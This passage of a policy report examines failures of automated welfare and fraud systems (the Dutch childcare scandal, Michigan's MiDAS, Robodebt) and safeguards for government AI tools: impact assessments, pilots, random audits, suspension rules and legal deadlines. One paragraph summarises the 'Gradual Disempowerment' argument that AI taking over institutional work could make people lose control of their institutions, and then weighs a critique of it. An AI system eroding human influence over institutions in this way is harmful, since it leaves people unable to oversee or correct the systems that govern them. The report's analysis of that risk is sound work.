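The model influenced whom officials investigated, but most of the damage came from what officials did next. According to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), from 2012 the authority regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their share of the costs. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) adds that the authority ordered parents to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes for the smallest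 mistakes. Under such a rule, a mother who received €10,000 a year for three years and underpaid her share by €200 would owe €30,000.

Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, gives an estimate of 26,000 people whom the authority wrongly treated as deliberate frauds. That averages only about 70 a week nationwide over the seven years from 2012 to 2019, which may be one reason so few people noticed. The authority stopped parents' allowances without giving reasons, and Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that parents asked for years what they had done wrong and got no answer. It also reports that the authority had a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were true, because it had to prove that its system was efficient.

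Dutch News reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from families caught up in the scandal. Some of these children might have been removed anyway, but debt and the loss of a home make removal more likely. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) mentions 23 cases in which the children were back in the family home, far fewer than 1,600, though the two figures may not cover the same families.

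A Dutch parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice" in 2020. In 2024 a second inquiry blamed the government, parliament and the courts, and found that the hunt for fraudsters had gone on for years largely unnoticed (NL Times, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"*, 2024). The inquiry's chair, van Nispen (2024), said when presenting the report that some of the suffering could not be repaired, such as people's feeling that the protections of the law had not applied to them.

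The redress has also gone wrong. In June 2026, NL Times (2026) reported that, according to the newspaper NRC, some compensation had gone to parents who were not entitled to it. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said it could not tell how many parents were involved without reassessing every file. Early in the recovery operation, officials had assumed that the authority's records of letters were incomplete, so the government decided to believe parents who said they had never received one. Complete records would have made this decision unnecessary, but it was probably fairer than making victims prove a negative for a second time.

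With proper reasons, many parents could have supplied the missing document before they lost the allowance, and an explanation of the model could have shown an auditor how it treated nationality. Neither would have relaxed the rule requiring full repayment. Even a fully interpretable model would have sent families, though perhaps different ones, to officials who applied that rule.

### MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan unemployment agency's computer system, MiDAS, decided by itself whether claimants had committed fraud. It used programmed rules, not machine learning, to make these findings. According to claimants who later sued the contractors, MiDAS searched for discrepancies between claimants' records and their employers', sent the claimants an online questionnaire and recorded fraud if they did not answer in time. The state acknowledged that nobody had double-checked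 the conclusions and that the system had added large penalties automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The agency then took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state admitted a 93% error rate for findings that no human had reviewed. By then it had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false and was still checking others. MiDAS had also searched six years of earlier claims, so some people had to answer questions about benefits from as far back as 2007, long after many would have thrown away their pay slips.

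The 20,000 false findings over about 100 weeks amount to at least 200 a week. If the agency had found the fault after ten weeks, it would have falsely accused about 2,000 people instead of 20,000. It could have found the fault without any special method by checking 20 unreviewed findings, of which 18 or 19 would likely have been wrong.

Redress took much longer than the scheme. The state announced refunds of US$20.8 million, but Democrats in the state legislature objected that these would not make up for the foreclosures and bankruptcies, Michigan Building Trades reported. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a class action begun in 2015 ended in a US$20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, with final approval in January 2024. That averages about US$6,700 each before legal fees. The state's attorney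 general said in *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval* that the settlement "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced".

A notice that stated the exact discrepancy would have helped claimants who saw it and still had their records. The others needed an official to look at the evidence before the agency took their money, because nothing else would have protected them.

### Institutions that cannot easily turn back

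Automation can also damage the public authority that uses it, as Indiana found after it replaced its career caseworkers. Robodebt's planners expected people to do almost everything online. When this did not happen, the department had to bring in many short-term and agency workers to answer calls, so it paid for both the system and the staff that the system was meant to make unnecessary.

Computer systems also tend to stay in use after the scandals they cause. In October 2022, seven years after MiDAS stopped deciding fraud cases by itself, the agency's director was still announcing "upcoming changes to the decade-old MIDAS computer system" (Michigan Attorney General, 2022). Contracts can also make it harder for an authority to change course. According to ANAO, Australia's health department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for aged care assessments in December 2024, almost a year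 before its algorithm started setting home-care funding. If the government now wants to change what assessors do, it may have to renegotiate these contracts.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies. They observe that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and officials. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions can ignore people's wishes with fewer consequences. People could gradually lose their influence over the institutions that govern them, along with the means to regain it, even if each step is sensible and no AI system is hostile or makes a sudden leap in ability. They consider this a possible route to an existential catastrophe.

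Robodebt offers some support for the first part of the argument. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly, and she wrote to the head of the department a year later. Software that carries out a rule does not raise such concerns. But the department did not engage with hers, so keeping people in the process does not guarantee that they have any influence.

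*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the theory for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. If progress stalls, or a crisis makes governments intervene, the loss of power may stop. Governments have abandoned automated systems before: Michigan ended automatic fraud findings, Australia gave up averaging and Amsterdam shelved its welfare model. A defender of the theory could reply that in Michigan and Australia the pressure came largely from courts and claimants' lawyers, and that it took years. According to the theory, those outside checks would themselves weaken. The cases are good evidence that authorities are slower to abandon systems they rely on, but they are much too small to settle whether societies could lose control altogether.

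### The harm of waiting

Leaving work to people also does harm through delays, though nobody is formally notified of it. In October 2025, about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged care assessment, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). The average wait was 53.5 days, not counting assessments in hospital. Some people in such a queue will fall, or exhaust the relative who looks after them, before help arrives.

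Suppose a tool halved this queue for 26 weeks, but its errors permanently harmed 52 people. About 56,600 fewer people would be waiting at any time, avoiding about 1.47 million person-weeks of waiting. The tool would prevent more permanent harm than it caused if waiting permanently harmed more than about one person in 28,000 each week. That seems quite likely among frail people living alone. An authority that rejects a tool because of its errors should therefore also estimate the harm caused by the queue.

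But this argument works only if the tool shortens the queue. The aged care algorithm probably does little for these 113,150 people, because they are still waiting for the interview that comes before it. More assessors or a shorter interview would help them more. An algorithm also cannot do much about the wait after approval when the cause is a limited budget.

People also make mistakes. Davy reports in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that the aged care minister defended the new system by saying that the previous one had allocated A$4 billion incorrectly. Davy accepts that this may be true, but replies that fixing such errors is not the same as building a system that older people can understand and contest. The figure alone also does not show how much of the money went to people who needed less and how much should have gone to people who needed more. If the department counted an allocation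 as incorrect whenever it differed from the new algorithm's result, the figure could not show that the algorithm is better.

Once someone admits an error, it is easier to correct and trace if software made it than if caseworkers did. If caseworkers make scattered mistakes in 2% of 2,000 weekly decisions, they harm 40 people a week indefinitely, and nobody can list the victims without reopening every file. A wrong rule in software can harm far more people, but the authority can correct it for everyone at once and search its records for the cases it affected. The Australian government could identify some 430,000 debts to refund because the same calculation had produced them.

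## Safeguards before and after a tool is put to use

Finding a faulty rule before it harms people is much better than tracing them afterwards. An authority can assess a tool, pilot it, tell people about it, check its output, review it again after changes and stop it if it fails. But it usually has to do these things only if the rules it works under place the tool in a high enough class.

### One summary tool under four tests

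None of the four tests below applies in Britain, but applying them to a tool like the British one that summarises asylum interviews shows how much the result depends on each test's wording.

The EU's AI Act lists helping authorities examine asylum claims as a high-risk use. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people is never exempt. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed, decides whether an exemption applies, under the supervision of national authorities. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that the exemptions are narrow and that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome.

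The draft nevertheless gives "neutral summaries" of asylum interviews as an example of an exempt preparatory task. A tool loses the exemption if, for instance, it adds something the applicant did not say, assesses her credibility or links her statements to the law. The example does not mention omissions, so a provider could describe the summary that left out the shopkeeper's corrupt policeman as neutral. Software that files documents, by contrast, is exempt only if it omits none of them. This may be because a summary has to omit something, but an omission can do the same damage in either case.

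The draft also exempts tools that summarise medical reports for officials deciding on healthcare benefits, provided that the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. The European Commission says that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class merely by requiring human involvement. Yet this exemption depends on a person reading the reports, and the provider claims it before anyone has used the tool. If officials later read only the summaries, the exemption is no longer justified, but someone has to notice that this is happening. The draft could also be read more strictly, because it treats a tool that prioritises issues in a live case as high-risk, and a summarising tool arguably does this when it selects what to include.

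In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the test for "high-impact" AI in an April 2025 memo, M-25-21. According to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, AI qualifies if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. An agency could argue that the principal basis of an asylum decision is the transcript, and that the AI summary is only a guide to it. That would be true only for officials who read the whole transcript. The agency could check whether they do by monitoring them, but the memo requires such monitoring only for tools already classed as high-impact.

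Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids this problem because it covers tools that merely support a decision, including summaries like this one. But the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of the country's immigration department, IRCC, classifies "creating summaries" and triaging applications as everyday administrative tasks that are not part of the decision-making process, and rates them low risk. It rates tools that inform decision makers, for example by matching data or recommending options, as medium risk. The strategy does not distinguish between summarizing a news article and summarizing an applicant's file. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* states that the department assesses every automated system that supports officers' decisions, but a team that relied on the strategy's table could conclude that its summary tool was not such a system.

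| Test | What determines the class | Result for an asylum summary |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 6(3) | A listed use, unless the task is narrow or preparatory | Exempt if neutral, on the draft's example |
| US, OMB memo | Whether the output is a principal basis for a serious decision | Depends on how officials use it |
| Canada, directive | Whether the tool makes or supports an administrative decision | Covered |
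| Canada, IRCC strategy | Whether the task is administrative or informs decision makers | Low risk, as the table stands |

A rules-based tool can fall outside the safeguards for a different reason. The AI Act covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, and the Commission's draft gives an example of a rules engine that does not. Robodebt's averaging would therefore probably have fallen outside the Act, although it harmed more people than most AI systems have. The Canadian directive does cover rules-based tools, but not those that only automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria. The law did not provide for averaging, so the directive should have covered it, but a department convinced its method was lawful might have called it a calculation. The directive also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects tax and pays family benefits.

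### Classifying a tool by what its errors can do

Tusikov and Haggart argue in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that the immigration department's distinction between low and medium risk is not useful if wrong information from a "low-risk" tool ends up in decisions. They report that a generative AI tool invented job duties for a woman seeking permanent residence, and that the department refused her because those duties did not match the experience she claimed. The department's table lists producing a document as an everyday task.

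The alternative is to classify a tool by the harm its errors could do, so that doing a clerical task no longer shields it from examination. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes a grid based on how much the task varies from case to case and whether an error could interfere with someone's human rights. Summarising asylum interviews scores high on both. Registering a benefit claim under a medical code is much more routine, but it would also need close scrutiny if a wrong code could make someone lose the benefit.

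This would bring many more tools under review. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* studied 200 government uses of AI and found that every one could pose some kind of risk. Suppose a ministry has 100 tools that affect its casework and a full assessment of each takes 40 working days. That is 4,000 working days, or about a year's work for 18 people. Those people might do more good by checking the outputs of the ten most dangerous tools. Staff might also come to treat the assessments as a form to complete.

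A tool's effect on decisions is also hard to know before anyone has used it. It seems sensible to presume that the effect is significant if one plausible error could deprive someone of their income, care or right to stay, and to relax the duties only after a study has found little effect. A short screening form would then be enough for translation software used on public leaflets. This approach puts the burden of proof on the authority that wants the tool, as Green also proposed for human oversight.

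### Impact assessments

An impact assessment is a structured attempt to predict whom a tool could harm and how. In Canada, it is an online questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada, the questions cover the system's design, algorithm, type of decision, impact and data, and are weighted differently. The total score determines which of four impact levels the system is assigned. Under the directive's 2023 text, a system at the third level needs approval from the department's top official, and one at the fourth needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

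The department fills in the questionnaire about its own tool, so it has some influence over how many duties it will face. The main check on this is publication, which lets outsiders dispute an answer such as "the system does not affect the decision". During an earlier review of the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments release their assessments and complete their peer reviews before launching a system, and the 2023 text requires both. An assessment published after launch can still inform critics, but by then the department has paid for the tool and trained its staff to use it.

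Some evidence suggests that assessments can work. The Dutch municipality that looked for hidden traces of origin in its benefits data stopped developing its model when it couldn't rule them out. The same control can fail if assessments are kept from the public. Campaigners found that the Home Office had published neither of its equality assessments for the British asylum tools, so nobody outside could test them. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, says it has published more assessments than any other federal body. That is a good sign for transparency, but the number alone is not evidence that the assessments changed any of its tools.

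### A pilot that can detect harm

An assessment can predict that a summary tool will omit facts, but only a trial can measure how often this leads to bad decisions. An authority should therefore first choose the smallest harm it would refuse to accept, and then work out how many cases it needs to detect it. Rearranging the earlier formula for two equal groups, one with the tool and one without, gives the number that each group needs:

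n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

As before, p is the share of sound decisions without the tool and d is the fall that the pilot should be able to detect. If half of decisions are sound to begin with:

| Fall in sound decisions to be detected | Cases in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 390 |
| 5 percentage points | about 1,570 |
| 2 percentage points | about 9,800 |

A pilot would need about 3,140 cases in total to detect a five-point fall, compared with 429 in the pilot of the asylum summary tool. This is less than a fifth of one month's cases, based on the figure of 17,515 a month used in an earlier estimate. Judging the decisions would take the most effort. If a reviewer needs two hours for each, the work would take about 6,300 hours, or four people for a year. That is substantial, but modest for a tool that will influence tens of thousands of decisions. Assigning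 cases to the two groups at random would stop differences between offices from distorting the result.

People in a live pilot face real consequences. An authority can reduce the risk to them by first running the tool on real files without showing officials the output. This test finds faults in the tool at no risk to claimants, but it cannot show how officials will respond to those faults, so a live trial has to follow.

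A pilot protects people only if the authority acts on the result. Amsterdam shelved its welfare model after a disappointing trial, whereas the Australian government launched Robodebt even though most people in its pilot had not responded. It helps to write down in advance which results will stop the launch, because officials who have spent years on a tool can easily explain away a bad result.

### Telling the person

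Notifying the person affected helps the authority check the facts, because that person knows them better than any official. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the 2023 text of the Canadian directive also requires departments to publish information about systems at impact level three or higher, including how the system works, how it supports the decision, what any reviews or audits found and what data was used to train it.

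An applicant like the Canadian one whose job duties the tool invented could recognise the error at once, but only if she saw the tool's text before the decision. She would learn almost nothing from a standard website notice that "we may use AI to support our work".

Notice helps some people more than others, however. A claimant with a lawyer and good English will find more errors than one without either, and MiDAS claimants in Michigan were harmed when the authority treated silence as agreement. People's corrections can reveal faults, but an authority cannot estimate its error rate from them, for the same reason that seven reports did not show that the British summaries were sound.

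### Checking random cases against the source files

To estimate an error rate, the authority has to pick cases at random and have someone compare the output with the full file. By the 3/n rule used earlier for tests of language models, showing that a rate is below 1% takes 300 clean cases. Each error found makes the task harder:

| Errors found in the sample | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
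|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | about 475 |
| 2 | about 630 |
| 3 | about 775 |

A low overall error rate can hide a much higher one in a small group. Suppose 5% of claimants speak a language that the transcription software handles badly. A random sample of 300 files would include only about 15 of theirs, and even if none of those had errors, the group's error rate could still be as high as 18%. To get 300 of their files by random sampling, the authority would have to check about 6,000 files, or about 6,600 to be 95% sure of reaching 300.

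Drawing 300 files directly from the group takes far less work, but the authority can do this only if it records who belongs to the group. DWP, for example, lacked this information for most protected characteristics when it analysed its advances model. An authority that wants the same assurance for twenty groups of equal size again needs 6,000 files, so it will have to choose the groups for which an error is most likely or most harmful.

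The asylum pilot allows a rough estimate of how long these checks would take. If each takes 72 minutes, as long as a transcript review without a summary, 300 checks would take 360 hours and 6,000 would take 7,200. At 23 minutes each, the roughly 55,000 summaries from the first three months would have saved about 21,000 hours. The smaller sample would use less than 2% of that saving and the larger one about a third. Staff time is therefore a weak reason to refuse to check 300 files a quarter, but checking enough files to cover every small group would remove much of the benefit the Home Office expected from the tool.

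These calculations assume that the checkers notice every error. If they notice only 60%, the authority needs 500 files in which they find no errors, instead of 300. It can measure how many errors they notice by mixing in some summaries with an important fact removed and counting how many of these they catch. The checkers should also read the source before the summary, so that the summary does not shape what they look for.

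A tool that selects cases also needs checks on the cases it passes over. Policy Options attributes three deaths from listeria in Canada in 2024 to the food inspection agency's reliance on an algorithm and bad data to choose which plants to investigate. Inspecting a few plants at random is the standard way to find what such an algorithm misses.

Random checks also help an authority find faults sooner. In the earlier example, a rule made 2% of decisions wrong, and an authority that waited for complaints about unexplained letters harmed 2,000 people before it acted. If it instead checked 25 random decisions a week and acted after three errors of the same kind, it would need about 150 checks on average, which would take six weeks. At 40 people a week, the rule would harm about 240 people in that time.

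### Fresh review when the use or the model changes

Results from a pilot apply only to the model, prompt and use that were tested. The Government of Canada treats a new use or an upgrade to a system's analytical capabilities as a reason for a new assessment, but not routine maintenance, security patches or retraining that does not significantly affect how the system works. The department must judge whether the effect of retraining is significant, which it may be unable to do without testing. DWP, for instance, treated the replacement of the whole method behind its medical matching tool as only a change request.

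In the EU, a change of use can move responsibility from the vendor to the authority. The European Commission explains that anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. For example, an asylum office that used a general office assistant to assess claimants' credibility could become responsible for the technical documentation of a model whose internal workings it has never seen. The vendor may also remain responsible if its sales material presents the assistant as suitable for almost anything, because a ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service is then not enough to keep the assistant out of the high-risk class.

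All these triggers depend on someone noticing a change. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes two rules that depend less on this. Under the first, the authority would approve a tool only for a specified use and would have to approve it again for any other. Under the second, a sunset clause, approval of a system with a high risk to human rights would lapse after a fixed time, so an authority that did nothing would lose permission to use it. Renewals could become automatic, so the authority should have to submit its latest error rates with each one.

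After a change of model, the authority can learn a lot from a small number of files by running both versions on the same ones. Suppose it runs both on 300 transcripts, and the new version does equally well on 285, worse on 12 and better on 3. If the two versions were equally good, those 15 differences should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time. Comparing two separate samples of 300 would rarely detect such a small decline.

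### The power to suspend a tool

Someone must be able to stop a tool and know when to do so. The National Law Review reports that US agencies must stop or pause using high-impact AI that does not meet the memo's minimum practices. These include testing before deployment, impact assessments, human oversight and a route to appeal. But the duty applies when procedures are missing, and a tool can go through every procedure and still produce bad results.

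An authority could also set a numerical limit on errors. If it regards an error rate of 1% as tolerable and one of 4% as unacceptable, it could agree to suspend the tool whenever a random sample of 300 cases contains eight or more errors. This rule would suspend the tool needlessly in about 1% of samples if the true error rate were 1%, and would suspend it about 91% of the time if the rate were 4%. The authority can choose other numbers, but should choose them before it sees the results. For a harm that it cannot undo, such as removing someone to a country where they would be in danger, a single confirmed case may be reason enough to stop.

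The officials who could have suspended Robodebt did not do so for years, despite legal advice and a tribunal ruling against averaging. Their budget depended on the scheme. Giving somebody outside the programme the power to suspend it would help, and Mackenzie-Gray Scott recommends an independent authority with enforcement powers, answerable to Parliament, along with compulsory incident reporting. Such an authority would see less detail than the department does, so it would rely on those reports being honest, unlike the explanation the Ombudsman received about Robodebt.

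An authority also needs a way to do the work without the tool. The Canadian directive requires plans for periods when a system at its higher impact levels is unavailable. A summary tool is easy to replace because officials can read the transcript, provided that the authority has not set targets they can meet only with summaries.

### When the duties apply

Most of these controls are still voluntary for many tools, or will be for some time:

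| | Date | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | In force | Directive for federal departments, amended in June 2025 |
| United States | April 2026 | Deadline for agencies to document compliance for high-impact AI |
| Australia | 10 December 2026 | Privacy policies must disclose certain automated decisions |
| EU | 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including benefits and asylum |
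| EU | 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The EU duties were due to apply in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses. According to the European Commission, older systems generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The EU's own large databases, several of which serve border and asylum work, must comply by the end of 2030. The delay gives authorities and vendors time to prepare, and the Commission had still not finished its guidance in May 2026. The delay also rewards authorities that introduce a tool before the rules apply.

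American agencies had 365 days from the memo to document their compliance. They must also report any waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. A waiver leaves a record that journalists and courts can examine, but an agency needs no waiver if it decides its summary tool is not high-impact. The public may then learn of the tool only from the agency's annual list of AI uses. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warns of fragmented governance and uneven protection for the people most affected. Two agencies could classify the same product differently even if they use it for similar decisions.

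Australia has no general framework yet, though the government has asked its Attorney-General to develop one. Its drafters must decide whether it will cover only AI or any software that makes or shapes a decision. Robodebt and the aged care algorithm, the two systems that did most to create demand for a framework, are both rules-based, so one limited to AI could exclude them.
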